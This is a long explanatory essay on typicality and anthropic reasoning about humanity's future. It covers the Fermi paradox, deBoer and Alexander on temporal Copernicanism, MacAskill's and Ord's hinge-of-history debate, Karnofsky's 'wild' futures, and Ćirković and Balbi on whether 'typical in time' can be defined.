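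If they do, a lifetime of 500 years would explain it well. Von Hoerner's calculation gives about 200 such species in the Galaxy at once if 500 years replaces his figure of 100,000. They would typically be thousands of light years apart and would die out before they could exchange messages.

Ćirković objects to universal self-destruction as an explanation because many separate civilisations would all have to meet the same end for their own local reasons. Suppose there have been 1,000 civilisations, each with a 1% chance of surviving and spreading visibly. The chance that none did so is

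0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

so collapse has to be almost certain for this explanation to work. Any explanation that relies on choices has the same difficulty. Corbet concedes that this may be the weakest link in his own proposal, since every civilisation in the Galaxy has to give up exploring, or never send out probes that copy themselves. A physical limit on technology would avoid the problem, but nobody has shown that there is one at so modest a level.

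Ćirković points out that whatever usually stops civilisations would probably stop us too. This is why Hanson and Bostrom hope we are alone in the Galaxy. If the difficult step is the evolution of intelligence, we have already passed it, and the absence of aliens is no warning about our future.

Haqq-Misra and Baum think the absence of aliens makes it somewhat more likely that we must give up exponential growth to avoid collapse. But they add that a civilisation may be able to grow safely until it has settled its whole solar system. In that case, an empty Galaxy would be compatible with centuries more of fast growth.

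## The opposite conclusion: nothing decisive is likely in our time

Other writers also assume that we live at a typical moment, but conclude that we should expect nothing decisive to happen, because decisive events are rare and a typical moment doesn't contain one. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the writer Freddie deBoer used this argument against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had predicted that artificial intelligence would soon transform the world. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer assumes they will last another 50,000. Harari may live for 100 of those 300,000 years, so deBoer argues that his life is unlikely to overlap with the most important period in human history, or even with a particularly important one.

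DeBoer gives the share as 0.33%, but the correct figure is 0.033%, or one in 3,000, so his error makes his case look ten times weaker than his premises allow. He adds that people tend to think their own time is special because they think they are special themselves. He therefore wants commentators to assume that we don't live in a particularly important period unless they have extraordinary evidence that we do.

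If thirty centuries out of 3,000 count as particularly important, the chance of living in one of them is 1%. But one of his readers thought that every century in recorded history had been a turning point, and on that view ours is almost certainly one too.

The 0.033% figure also assumes that the most important period is equally likely to fall in any century, which doesn't fit deBoer's own account of history. He lists electrification, sanitation, germ theory and flight among the advances that matter far more than the iPhone, and dates them to between about 1830 and 1970. Those 140 years are less than 0.05% of his 300,000 years, and they ended 54 years before he wrote. If the most consequential inventions so far all came in such a short time, we have little reason to expect whatever comes next to be evenly spread.

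Another reader compared the calculation to using the usual accident rate to estimate your chance of dying on a plane that has just lost a wing. The lost wing stood for nuclear weapons, which did not exist for most of those 300,000 years.

### Three clocks

Scott Alexander, whom deBoer had criticised by name, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024). He thinks humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported American missiles. That was 41 years before deBoer wrote. If such an event were equally likely to fall at any time in 300,000 years, the chance of it falling in the last 41 would be about 0.014%. His other example is climate change, though he concedes that a larger change happened about 130,000 years ago, over several thousand years.

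Alexander chose these examples because they are recent, so they don't show how often important events happen. But they do show that some kinds of event don't keep to the calendar. He distinguishes three kinds by the clock they follow:

- Asteroid strikes follow years. A lifetime of 100 years has a 0.03% chance of containing the largest strike in 300,000.
- Great playwrights follow births. About 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now, so there is roughly a 7% chance that the greatest playwright so far is one of them.
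- Inventions, and dangers such as nuclear weapons that come from them, follow technological and economic growth.

World output was about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born and is about $120 trillion now, so two-thirds of all growth in absolute terms happened during his life. Alexander prefers to measure growth in proportion to what came before. A tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 adds more grain than farming did if it raised the harvest from 10 to 100, but farming was obviously the more important invention. Output has tripled in deBoer's lifetime, and it has grown about 700-fold since the year 1, so the share of proportional growth is

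ln 3 / ln 700 ≈ 0.17

Alexander puts it at about 20%. When he uses productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) instead of total output, he gets about 15%, which he takes as the chance that the most exciting advance in history so far came during deBoer's life.

He uses Robin Hanson's definition of a singularity as an economic change as large as farming or industry. Two such changes have happened, so he doubles 15% and gets a prior of about 30% that another will come within our lifetimes. As a check, he notes that the Industrial Revolution was three or four lifetimes ago.

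This is a reasonable rough estimate, but it assumes that growth continues. If two changes fell at random along the growth so far, a stretch with 15% of that growth would contain 0.3 changes on average. The chance is the same for the next lifetime only if output grows by roughly the same proportion as it did in the last one. At 2% growth a year, output would take 55 years to triple again. If growth stopped in 2040, Alexander's clock would stop too, and the chance of another such change would be much lower than 30%.

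Alexander is less sure about an apocalypse. Like Leslie, he points out that if the world ended tomorrow, about 7% of all humans who had ever lived would be alive at the end, so being one of them would be unremarkable. That doesn't make the end 7% likely, because the world might last until trillions more people have been born. Alexander acknowledges this difficulty and says he doesn't know how to get from the share of humans alive to the probability of an apocalypse, though he tentatively offers 7%.

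### The most influential century

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He meant that humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period if we act wisely in the next few centuries. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) turned this into a claim he could assess, the *hinge of history* claim that the present is the most influential time there will ever be. A time is influential, in his sense, if someone who cares about the long-run future could do a lot of good by spending resources directly then, rather than investing them for later. Influence also depends on knowledge, so hunter-gatherers who could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it did not live at an influential time.

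MacAskill knows of two views that would imply something like the hinge claim. The first is that we live in a "time of perils", in which we can destroy ourselves but are not yet wise enough to avoid it, and that the danger will fall to a very low level if we survive this period. The second is that people will soon develop a technology, most likely advanced AI, that lets whoever controls it fix their values permanently, which he calls value lock-in.

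His case against the hinge claim starts from a simple count. If civilisation lasts for n centuries, exactly one of them is the most influential, so before looking at any evidence we should give ours a probability of 1/n. To get a rough value for n, he supposed a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, until stars stop forming naturally. A trillion years is ten billion centuries, so the expected number of centuries is at least

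10,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000,000

which gives a prior of one in a million. If only the first tenth of that time could contain the hinge, the prior is still only 1 in 100,000.

#### Why he finds the claim fishy

Improbable things happen all the time, and we are often right to believe in them. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but if you see the cards in that order, you should believe it. You should be more suspicious if they come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, because an obvious alternative explanation is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls an outcome like this "fishy". If we seem to live at the most influential time ever, the obvious alternative explanation is that we have reasoned badly.

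MacAskill gives several reasons to suspect this. We notice what is happening around us far more than events in the distant past or future. People who want the world to do more about extinction, among whom he includes himself, might unconsciously overstate the risk. People have also been bad at judging the importance of their own times. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020, revised 2022) quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rest of China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". That moment mattered a great deal to China, but it was probably not the most influential in all of history.

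MacAskill then estimates how much the evidence should raise the odds that we live at the hinge. If we did, we would surely see signs of it. He guesses that people in only one of the last hundred centuries would have seen equally strong signs by mistake. The signs therefore multiply the odds by 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. To reach 1 in 10, they would have to multiply the odds by more than 10,000. For comparison, a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance multiplies the odds of its hypothesis by about three.

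The guess that only one century in a hundred would misleadingly look like the hinge seems low. His own examples of times that might have seemed like the hinge include the beginnings of several world religions, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars. If ten of the last hundred centuries showed such signs, seeing them in our century would multiply the odds that it is the hinge by only ten.

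Nevertheless, he ended up with a probability of between 0.1% and 1%, which he called "very made-up and very unstable". This is at least 100 times his prior. He raised his estimate because our time is unusual whatever we think about AI or weapons. We live early in history, on a single planet, and during very fast growth.

#### Growth as evidence for the hinge

In the paper's first version, MacAskill calls fast growth the strongest argument for an unusually influential present. When technology advances quickly, people get through more of the possible inventions in each century, so they are more likely to reach one that decides the future. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls within a phase of fast growth, and that this phase can last at most 10,000 years. Each of its hundred centuries then has an average chance of

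10% / 100 = 0.1%

which is the bottom of his range. So the acceleration that others treat as a sign of an early end is, for MacAskill, a reason to think that our time matters more than most.

He sees two limits to this. Fast growth doesn't favour our century over the next several, which may have it too. It also makes long-term plans harder to carry out, because nobody can predict how technology will affect them. A far-sighted person can therefore expect to do less good.

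Someone might instead claim only that ours is one of the ten most influential centuries. On MacAskill's count, that is only ten times as likely as ours being the most influential. It also changes the practical advice, because if a more influential century is still to come, people who care about the long run may do better to save their resources for it.

### Ord's declining prior

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in a comment on MacAskill's 2019 post. He agreed that no available evidence could overcome a prior of one in a million, but thought the prior was wrong. Time has no known end, so a prior that gives every century the same chance has to stop at some arbitrary date. Ord thinks a prior should instead get smaller as we go further into the future.

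He had a second reason, which concerns events that can happen only once. If humanity dies out in 2100, it can't die out in 2200, and a permanent lock-in of values also rules out later ones. Early centuries therefore have an advantage. If the chance of such an event is h in every century that reaches it, the chance that it first happens in century n is

h × (1 − h)^(n − 1)

which falls exponentially.

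We don't know h. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with problems of this kind by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of n centuries without the event is then the average of (1 − h)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 such centuries is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next century is also quiet. The chance that the event happens in it is therefore

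1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)

This is *Laplace's rule of succession*. By Ord's figure, *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives 1 in 2,002 for this century. Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior for an unknown chance, which gives more weight to values of h near 0 and 1. The result is then 1/(2n + 2), or 1 in 4,002. This prior differs from the Jeffreys prior for durations, which underlies Gott's rule.

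Ord then switched to measuring history in lives, which he thinks is right because a century with more people in it has more chances to produce a decisive event. He assumed that about one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, and treated the coming century as a twentieth of human history so far. The probability of a decisive event in that century is then about 1 in 20 with Laplace's rule and 1 in 40 with the Jeffreys prior. Evidence could easily raise either figure above 10%.

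The figures are higher if we count births. At the present rate, the next century will have about 13.4 billion births, compared with 117 billion so far, and Laplace's rule then gives roughly 1 in 11. Another commenter suggested counting years of life, which would give between 1 in 14 and 1 in 7.

Ord also described his prior as giving each order of magnitude of time an equal chance, so that the event is as likely to come between centuries 10 and 100 as between centuries 100 and 1,000. This is true of the prior behind Gott's rule but not of Laplace's, which puts 91% of the chance in the first ten centuries and only 8% in the next ninety. That is a problem because no such event happened in the first 2,000 centuries.

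### What MacAskill answered

When another commenter asked about this, Ord conceded that Laplace's rule gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without the event. MacAskill argued that 2,000 centuries without it should make us doubt the prior. For example, someone might initially give equal probability to Laplace's prior and a fixed risk of one in a million per century. Going 2,000 centuries without the event is about 2,000 times as likely under the fixed risk as under Laplace's prior. Their confidence in Laplace's prior should then fall to 0.05%, which makes the chance of the event in the next century only about 1 in 800,000.

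Ord accepted that reasoning of this kind would reduce or eliminate the advantage of his prior. But the size of the effect depends on whether we measure time in centuries or births. If we count births and apply both priors to blocks of 13.4 billion, there have been fewer than nine blocks so far. You would still give Laplace's prior about 9% of your confidence, and the chance of the event in the next block would be about 0.9%. Switching from centuries to births makes a difference of several thousandfold.

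MacAskill also objected that someone has to choose when the quiet period began. If we count in centuries, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 1 in 5 starting from 1700, 1 in 122 from the start of farming, and 1 in 2,002 from the start of our species. The count could also start with the first mammals. Ord answered that the starting point matters much less if we count lives, because so few people lived in the distant past. This is true for very early dates but not for recent ones. A count from 1950 would include only about 9.7 billion births, and the rule would give a chance of more than 1 in 3.

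MacAskill also objected that the chances don't add up to one. Suppose you know that there will be only three people. Laplace's rule gives the first person a 1/2 chance of being the most influential. If it isn't the first, the second has a 1/3 chance, and if it isn't the second either, the third has a 1/4 chance. The total is

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 3/4

But somebody must be the most influential of the three. The rule does equally badly with strength. Under it, the first person would be 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if billions of people were sure to follow.

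The missing quarter is the chance that the event never happens. This makes sense for extinction or lock-in, but not for the title of most influential person, which someone must hold. Ord agreed that he wouldn't use the rule for a superlative like "strongest" if he knew how many people there would be. He was interested in events that prevent anything similar from happening later.

As MacAskill pointed out, he and Ord were therefore assessing different propositions. Ord asked how likely lock-in or extinction is this century, while MacAskill asked how likely it is that this is the most influential time. If values became locked in this century in a way that nobody alive could have foreseen or changed, the century would not be influential in MacAskill's sense. Another commenter compared the first year somebody was called Steve with the year that had the most Steves. We should expect firsts to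 cluster early in history, but the year with the most Steves could come at almost any time.

Ord thought the two propositions were still closely linked. If humanity ended in the next century, nobody would be surprised to learn that the next century, or ours, had been the most influential. So anyone who gives our century a one in a million chance of being the most influential must also give extinction in the next century a tiny chance. That is far too strong a conclusion to draw without examining specific risks such as nuclear war and engineered diseases.

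MacAskill's last worry was that the rule could apply to too many events at once. The rule gives the same chance to a lock-in of Kantian values, a lock-in of fascist values and a lock-in of any values at all, which can't be right. Ord would first estimate how long it would take for each event to have an even chance of happening, and use Laplace's rule only to adjust for the time that has passed. This avoids the contradiction but makes the answer depend on someone's judgement about each event.

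MacAskill did not adopt the proposal in his paper, calling it "a red herring". He thinks the reasons for expecting early people to have more influence belong in the evidence, not the prior. The order in which we consider these reasons shouldn't matter if we count each one once. One commenter on the original post tried to do this by averaging over simple ways influence might rise or fall over time, and got about a 2% chance that the most influential moment comes in the next ten centuries.

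### The assumption of a vast future

By 2020, MacAskill had made the claim more precise. It now said that hardly anyone, past or future, has more influence than we do, even though the total number of people will be "truly astronomical". Under SSA, if n people ever live, your prior chance of being among the m most influential is m/n. With a hundred trillion people and a million places at the top, MacAskill gets

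1,000,000 / 100,000,000,000,000 = 1 in 100 million

If humans settle a small part of the galaxy and number a trillion trillion, the chance falls to one in a million trillion.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this changes the subject. People who say we live at the hinge usually mean that our survival is in doubt, but MacAskill's version of the claim includes that humanity will survive for a very long time. If we learned it was true, we could stop worrying about extinction, which is the opposite of what Parfit had in mind.

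Mogensen suggests that the claim should require only a large *expected* number of future people, and shows that the prior is then much higher. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million centuries remain, counting this one. The expected number is about 900,000, and it is tempting to conclude that our century has a 1 in 900,000 chance of being the most influential of those that remain. The correct method is to average the chances:

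0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 0.1

In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive when he wrote are the last people ever to live. This alone gives each of them at least a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from then on, which is about 13 orders of magnitude above MacAskill's lowest figure.

Mogensen's arithmetic is right, but nearly all of the 10% comes from the case in which nobody lives after this century, which would make it the most influential of the remaining centuries by default. One of Ord's critics had made a similar point about Ord's prior, which makes high influence fairly likely only by making a short future likely. Neither prior gives us much chance of having great influence over a vast future.

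Knowing the date matters here. If we knew that humanity would either die out this century or go on to number 100 trillion, and that the outcome was up to us, our century would be the hinge in both cases and the 1/n prior would no longer matter. By the doomsday argument, our early place in the order of births would still be evidence for extinction, but not against our century being the hinge.

Ord's critic listed the possible explanations if we seem to be both very early and very influential. We could be extremely lucky. We could be wrong about being early, because the future is short or because we live in a simulation. Or we could be wrong about our influence. People who expect an early end favour the explanation that the future is short, while MacAskill doubts that we are so influential. Assuming that we are typical makes it less likely that we are both early and influential, but it doesn't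 show which of the two to reject.

MacAskill can still allow for a vast future because he accepts SIA, which cancels the shift in probability towards a smaller total number of humans. He still treats us as a random draw within each possible history, so he can consistently say that we are unlikely to be the most influential people in it. But someone who accepts SSA without SIA can't take reassurance from his argument, because the same reasoning makes a vast future very unlikely.

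He also has an argument that doesn't depend on typicality. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew of almost no way to protect humanity from extinction, and held moral views that most of us now find appalling. This person would have done better to pass resources on to us than to spend them directly. By the same reasoning, we should expect future people to know more than we do and to use our resources better.

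Mogensen replies that the comparison with 1600 mainly shows that we are more influential than people in the past, which is also a claim that we are special. He also thinks MacAskill compares the wrong things, because a rising trend gives us no reason to wait if investment has become more valuable at the same rate as direct spending.

### Karnofsky's "wild" futures

In "All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild", part of Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century* (2021), Holden Karnofsky argues that it may be impossible to hold a view of the long-run future in which our situation is ordinary. He thinks there is a good chance of an explosion in productivity by 2100, after which our descendants, or machines, could spread through the galaxy. We would then be among the first of a vast number of people, living at the start of the brief period in which an almost lifeless galaxy fills up.

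He compares this with a "conservative" view, on which the expansion comes much later, perhaps in 500 years, or perhaps after civilisations have risen and fallen for 100,000 years. On a chart of the galaxy's history, which covers billions of years, the difference between 2100 and 100,000 years from now is less than one pixel wide, so we would be extraordinarily early either way.

That leaves the "skeptical" view, that we will never spread through the galaxy. Space travel might be too hard, people might not want to go, or humanity might destroy itself first. Karnofsky gives these and similar possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%. But he thinks it would be strange to be nearly certain that one of them will hold, because that would require great confidence about the limits of technology or the choices of people who don't exist yet.

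Karnofsky uses "wild" in two senses. His own view and the conservative one are wild because they make our time very unusual. The sceptical view is wild only when someone holds it with near certainty. If it is true, our time may be much less unusual, especially if humanity doesn't last long. So Karnofsky shows only that we can't be sure our time is ordinary.

*The most important century is not unlikely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the obvious objection to Karnofsky's timeline. If a civilisation fills the galaxy, a randomly chosen human should live billions of years after us. Someone who accepts SSA would take this as evidence for the sceptical view. Karnofsky accepts the coincidence that we live so early because the galaxy looks empty and expansion looks possible. He thinks a strange conclusion is reasonable if we are in a strange situation.

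Living in an unusual period of 100,000 years does not make it likely that this century is unusual. Karnofsky calculates in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that if someone will launch a galactic civilisation in the next 1,000 centuries, each century has an average chance of 1 in 1,000. A 10% probability of a launch in the next 100 centuries gives the same average. He had given this century a 15–30% chance of being the most important, which is at least 150 times higher, so he agrees that he needs further evidence.

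Part of that evidence comes from another change in how time is measured. Karnofsky cites a report that forecasts artificial general intelligence using almost no information about how AI research was going. The report counted from 1956, when researchers began to work on the problem in earnest. It used the same kind of rule as Ord and gave a probability of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. One could instead count from 10,000 years ago, on the grounds that people have been working towards AI all that time. This makes less difference than one might expect if we measure effort by researchers' time or computing power, since nearly all of both is recent.

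The 20% is for the technology alone. Karnofsky adds two further steps, that humans soon stop being the main force in world events and that whatever replaces them can build a stable galactic civilisation. He gives each a probability of at least 50% if the previous step happens. Starting from 20%, that leaves

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%

for this to be the most important century in his full sense. Most of his higher figure therefore has to come from evidence about AI itself, and not from our place in history.

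### Different propositions, different answers

The low and high estimates look like a disagreement about one question, but they concern several:

| Proposition | What gets equal weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| This is the most influential of a million centuries | Each century | 0.0001% |
| One lifetime overlaps with the most important period in 300,000 years | Each year | 0.033% |
| Extinction or lock-in happens this century, with centuries as the clock | Each possible level of risk | 0.05% |
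| Extinction or lock-in happens this century, with lives as the clock | Each possible level of risk | 5% |
| The growth phase that began in 1700 ends within a century | Each point in the phase | 23% |
| A change as large as farming or industry happens within a lifetime | Each equal step of proportional growth | 30% |

Most of these views could be reasonable at the same time. A change as large as industrialisation might come this century and leave people just as able to shape the future as before, with a larger change still to follow. A transition might also happen that nobody could influence, in which case this century would not be the hinge in MacAskill's sense.

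But the probability depends on what we give equal weight to. Suppose we know that some decisive event will happen in the next million centuries. If each century is equally likely, the chance that it comes in the first thousand is 0.1%. If each order of magnitude is equally likely, the chance is 50%, because the first thousand centuries cover three of the six orders of magnitude. Both assumptions are meant to express ignorance of the date. To choose between them, we need to know something about what causes the event, such as whether it becomes more likely with time, with the number of people or with new technology.

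The low figures also depend on humanity having a long future. If growth ended in extinction this century, human history would total only about 3,000 centuries, and the chance that the last was the most influential would no longer be one in a million. We therefore can't use that figure to rule out extinction, since we get it only by assuming that we survive.

It also isn't evidence that fast growth will continue. Suppose growth stops in 2090 because families are small and energy is expensive, and a small population then lives much as we do for thousands of years. The acceleration phase would end soon, but deBoer would still be right that nothing decisive happened in our time.

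## Whether "typical in time" can be defined

Ćirković and Balbi argue that "typical in time" has no definite meaning over the history of the universe, so we shouldn't draw conclusions from it. They don't claim that we live at an unusual time. Their objection applies both to people who infer an early end and to people who expect nothing decisive, since both assume that there is such a thing as a typical moment.

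They accept typicality in space. Take some quantity A that we can measure where we are, such as the share of our galaxy's ordinary matter that is still gas. We are typical in this respect if

|A(here) − average of A over space| < ε

where ε is some small number. On small scales the average jumps about, because matter clumps into planets, stars and galaxies. On large scales the universe looks much the same everywhere, which cosmologists call the *cosmological principle*, so the average settles down as we include more space. Many measurable features work the same way. Anyone who says that the Sun is an ordinary star can survey other stars and check.

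The obvious counterpart for time is to average from the Big Bang to some date t, and then let t grow:

average of A up to t = (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ A(s) ds

In the standard model of cosmology, the universe expands for ever, so t can grow without limit. As it does, the averages of most things we care about shrink to zero. Galaxies, for example, should have lost all their stars by about 10¹⁹ years after the Big Bang. They would therefore have stars for at most 1% of the first 10²¹ years, and at most a millionth of the first 10²⁵ years.

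*Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) also notes that we look very atypical in such a universe, because we observe it only a finite time after its beginning. But the same would be true of any observer. Even someone living 10¹⁰⁰ years from now would have a finite past and an endless future, so we can't infer anything about our date from being atypical in this sense.

Some cosmologists have nevertheless applied a kind of doomsday argument to the universe itself. In an endless future, random fluctuations should occasionally produce short-lived conscious observers, called *Boltzmann brains*, which would eventually far outnumber observers who evolved. Since we seem to have evolved, some infer that the theory predicting this future is wrong or that the universe will end in a finite time. Ćirković and Balbi reply that the argument is much weaker without the assumption that we are typical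 in time.

### The theory that made all times alike

The *steady-state* theory would have given time a well-defined average. Fred Hoyle, and separately Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, proposed in 1948 that the universe expands but never changes its overall appearance. Bondi and Gold started from the *perfect cosmological principle*, that on large scales the universe looks the same at every place and time. *The life cycle of scientific principles* (2025) quotes their declaration that "all our arguments will be based on it". Expansion should thin matter out, so they concluded that new matter must keep appearing. According to *Historical Aspects of Post-1850 Cosmology* (2014), Bondi thought it simpler to keep the principle than the conservation of matter.

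In a steady-state universe, the average of any large-scale quantity over time equals its present value, and every epoch is typical. But in the late 1950s, radio source counts by Martin Ryle's group in Cambridge conflicted with the steady-state theory. *Cosmologists in the dark* (2009) adds that quasars, very bright and distant objects, showed that strong radio sources had been more common in the past. Then in 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson discovered the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from a hot early universe. *Quasi-Steady-State and Related Cosmological Models* (2012) says this discovery "killed an already dying theory".

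Ćirković and Balbi complain that Gott began his 1993 paper with the successes of the Copernican principle and left out this failure. The complaint is fair, since Gott was extending the principle to time and the best-known earlier attempt to do that had failed. Ćirković and Balbi mention that some theories of inflation might bring the perfect principle back for a whole multiverse, but physicists don't yet know how to take averages over a multiverse.

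A changing universe also casts doubt on the assumption that technological species appear at a steady rate, which the calculations about young and old species relied on. If the universe became hospitable only recently, most existing species would be young however long they were going to last. Ćirković, in *Too Early?*, used this idea to explain why we don't belong to a civilisation that spans the galaxy, as most observers would if even a tenth of civilisations grew that large. Instead of saying that very few civilisations become large, he would say that very few have become large *so far*. Gamma-ray bursts, explosions that could destroy life across much of a galaxy, were more frequent in the past. In his model, the chance that a small civilisation has become large by time t is

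p(t) = p₀ × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where p₀ is the chance once conditions are good and τ measures how slowly they improve.

The idea is reasonable, but the model needs an extreme value of τ. Ćirković gives small civilisations 10¹⁰ members and large ones 10¹⁹, and takes p₀ to be about 0.1. For even half of all observers to live in small civilisations, τ would have to be about 100 million times the time elapsed so far. He suggests that there may be several difficult steps. With eight of them, each τ need only be about ten times the elapsed time.

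### Living while stars still form

Ćirković and Balbi work through the history of star formation in more detail. Galaxies make stars out of gas and gradually use it up. Dividing the gas in a galaxy's disc by the rate at which it turns into stars gives how long the gas will last at the present rate. For most of a sample of 61 nearby spiral galaxies, this time is less than 3 billion years. When they allow for gas that falls in from outside, gas that stars return, and the minimum gas density needed for stars to form, the median time doesn't rise much and may even fall slightly.

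We therefore live during a fairly brief era of star formation, and the average rate of star formation over an endless future is zero. Observers may be able to exist long after this era ends, so our existence may not explain why we live during it. The smallest stars, called red dwarfs or M-dwarfs, shine for up to 10¹³ years, and some have planets that may be habitable. If star formation lasts 20 billion years in all, that is only 0.2% of the time for which such stars could support observers.

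They describe this as a conflict with typicality in time, but if the term has no meaning, we can't be atypical either. The example works better as evidence that the term is hard to define. Averaging over all time gives zero, and averaging over times with observers requires knowing whether red dwarfs host observers.

Astronomers can at least calculate what would follow in each case. In *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016) estimated how life on habitable planets is distributed over time, from the first stars, 30 million years after the Big Bang, to the death of the last red dwarfs about ten trillion years after it. They avoid the problem of an endless future by counting only life that needs a star. They assumed that star formation fades over about 50 billion years, far longer than Ćirković and Balbi's figure, but shortening this to 20 billion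 made no noticeable difference.

The most likely time for life is now if only stars like the Sun have living planets, but about ten trillion years from now if the smallest stars have them too. Loeb and colleagues say that finding life around Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, with 12% of its mass, would mean we had about a 0.1% chance of arriving this early.

So we can define typicality in cosmic time, at least for inhabited planets, and whether we are typical depends on whether red dwarfs are too dangerous for life. Young red dwarfs give off flares and ultraviolet light that could strip away a planet's atmosphere. Someone who insists that we are typical should predict that this usually happens, which astronomers can test with telescopes. If the prediction fails, we may still be early by chance, and as Hartle and Srednicki argue, a theory isn't false merely because it makes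 us atypical. But the calculation assumes that every habitable planet has the same chance of life, and it counts planets regardless of how many observers live on them.

### Half-time

Intelligent beings may not behave as predictably as red dwarfs burn. Ćirković and Balbi expect advanced civilisations to alter their surroundings so much that their choices could dominate any average over the far future. In their example from biology, people might one day design genomes unlike any that evolved. Whether today's genomes are typical of life over Earth's whole history would then depend on what those people decided to make. Likewise, we can't work out a civilisation's average level of technology, or its average growth rate, without knowing what its later members will want.

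They compare calling the present typical to leaving a football match at half-time because the score is typical enough. They add that we may have seen as little as 10⁻⁸⁰ of cosmic history.

A 3–0 score at half-time is good evidence about the result of a football match because fans know that a match lasts 90 minutes and have seen plenty of others. We are in a much weaker position, because we have seen only part of one technological civilisation's history and don't know how far through it we are.

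### Is a civilisation's lifetime a suitable span?

Ćirković and Balbi accept that we can sensibly assume typicality within a restricted span, such as the Sun's lifetime or the star-forming era, if we know enough about how the relevant conditions change during it. This seems to help the argument from fast growth, which requires typicality only within the lifetime of a technological civilisation, not over the whole future of the universe.

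But this span is a poor candidate. Physicists can calculate the Sun's lifetime from its mass, without using the date at which we observe it. Nobody can do this for a civilisation, and the argument is supposed to estimate how long its future will be. Conditions haven't been uniform so far either, since the time the world economy takes to double has fallen from about 6,000 years to 38. The dispute is over whether the later part of the span will be a plateau, a slow decline or nothing at all.

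We would hardly need to assume that we were typical of the span if we knew enough to define it. For example, if waste heat will stop growth by about 2440, a growth phase that began in 1700 is at least 44% over, which we can calculate from the dates and the physics. Or if we had records of a thousand earlier civilisations, we could look up what happened to those that reached our stage, as an insurer uses a table of ages at death.

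Lifetimes may not have a typical value. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) study how long detectable signs of technology last, and warn that the possible lifetimes could vary so widely that their average describes hardly any of them. Suppose lifetimes range from one year to a billion years, with each tenfold range equally likely. The median is then about 32,000 years, but the mean is about 48 million, and 85% of lifetimes are shorter than the mean. Raising the assumed maximum to ten billion years multiplies the mean by nine.

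### A distribution instead of an average

Defenders of the argument have a good reply, which is that they need a probability distribution over possible histories and not an average over cosmic time. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, show this for the doomsday argument. Imagine a person called Alice, who is the k-th human to be born, and let N be the total number of humans who will ever live. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly Alice's memories exists by the probability that she is the one doing the reasoning:

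P(Alice's evidence given N) = ε × 1/N if N ≥ k, and 0 otherwise

Here ε is the tiny chance that the person born k-th has all of Alice's other characteristics. It doesn't depend on N, so it cancels when Alice compares different totals, leaving the doomsday argument's usual factor of 1/N. She needs starting probabilities for the totals, but doesn't need to know the age or fate of the universe.

Brewer and colleagues also argue that nobody needs to have made a random draw. In the Monty Hall problem, where a prize is behind one of three doors, you can give each door a probability of one third without believing that the prize was placed at random. To justify 1/N, they imagine a professor writing a program that will analyse its user's memories. The professor can't predict which of the N possible users will run it.

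This answers the objection about averages as long as the total number of people is finite. With infinitely many people, 1/N would be zero for everyone, and we would face the same problem as with the infinite queue in the shooting room. But even an endless universe needn't contain infinitely many humans.

In *The Noonday Argument*, Lacki holds that a valid argument from typicality requires a specific model of what happens physically and what each observer would see. On this approach, the doomsday argument can work for an outside observer, but it fails when people apply it to themselves.

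Even if we accept the factor of 1/N, a forecast depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Balbi and Grimaldi let the probability density of a lifetime L be proportional to 1/L^α, where a larger α makes long lifetimes rarer. They assume that signals start at a steady rate and that we are more likely to detect long ones. With α = 1, there is a 95% chance that a signal we detect lasts less than about 950 million years. With α = 3, that limit falls to 20 years. One reason they give for a larger α is that running a transmitter for longer takes more energy. But this is a fact about transmitters, and assuming that we are typical does not help us choose α.

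### A committee of probabilities

Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, points out that someone who knows nothing about the future can't avoid a forecast like Gott's just by refusing to assume that we are typical. Any definite assumption about our place in human history gives some forecast. If we assumed, for example, that we were born about a tenth of the way through, we would predict about ten times as many births in total as there have been so far. He therefore blames these forecasts on the way we represent ignorance.

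His companion paper, *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (2014), gives the example of whether Shakespeare's *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words. Most people have no idea. If they treat 20,000 possible lengths as equally likely, they have to give this one a probability of 1 in 20,000. They might give a similar probability to a claim they firmly disbelieve, so a single probability doesn't distinguish having no idea from thinking something very unlikely.

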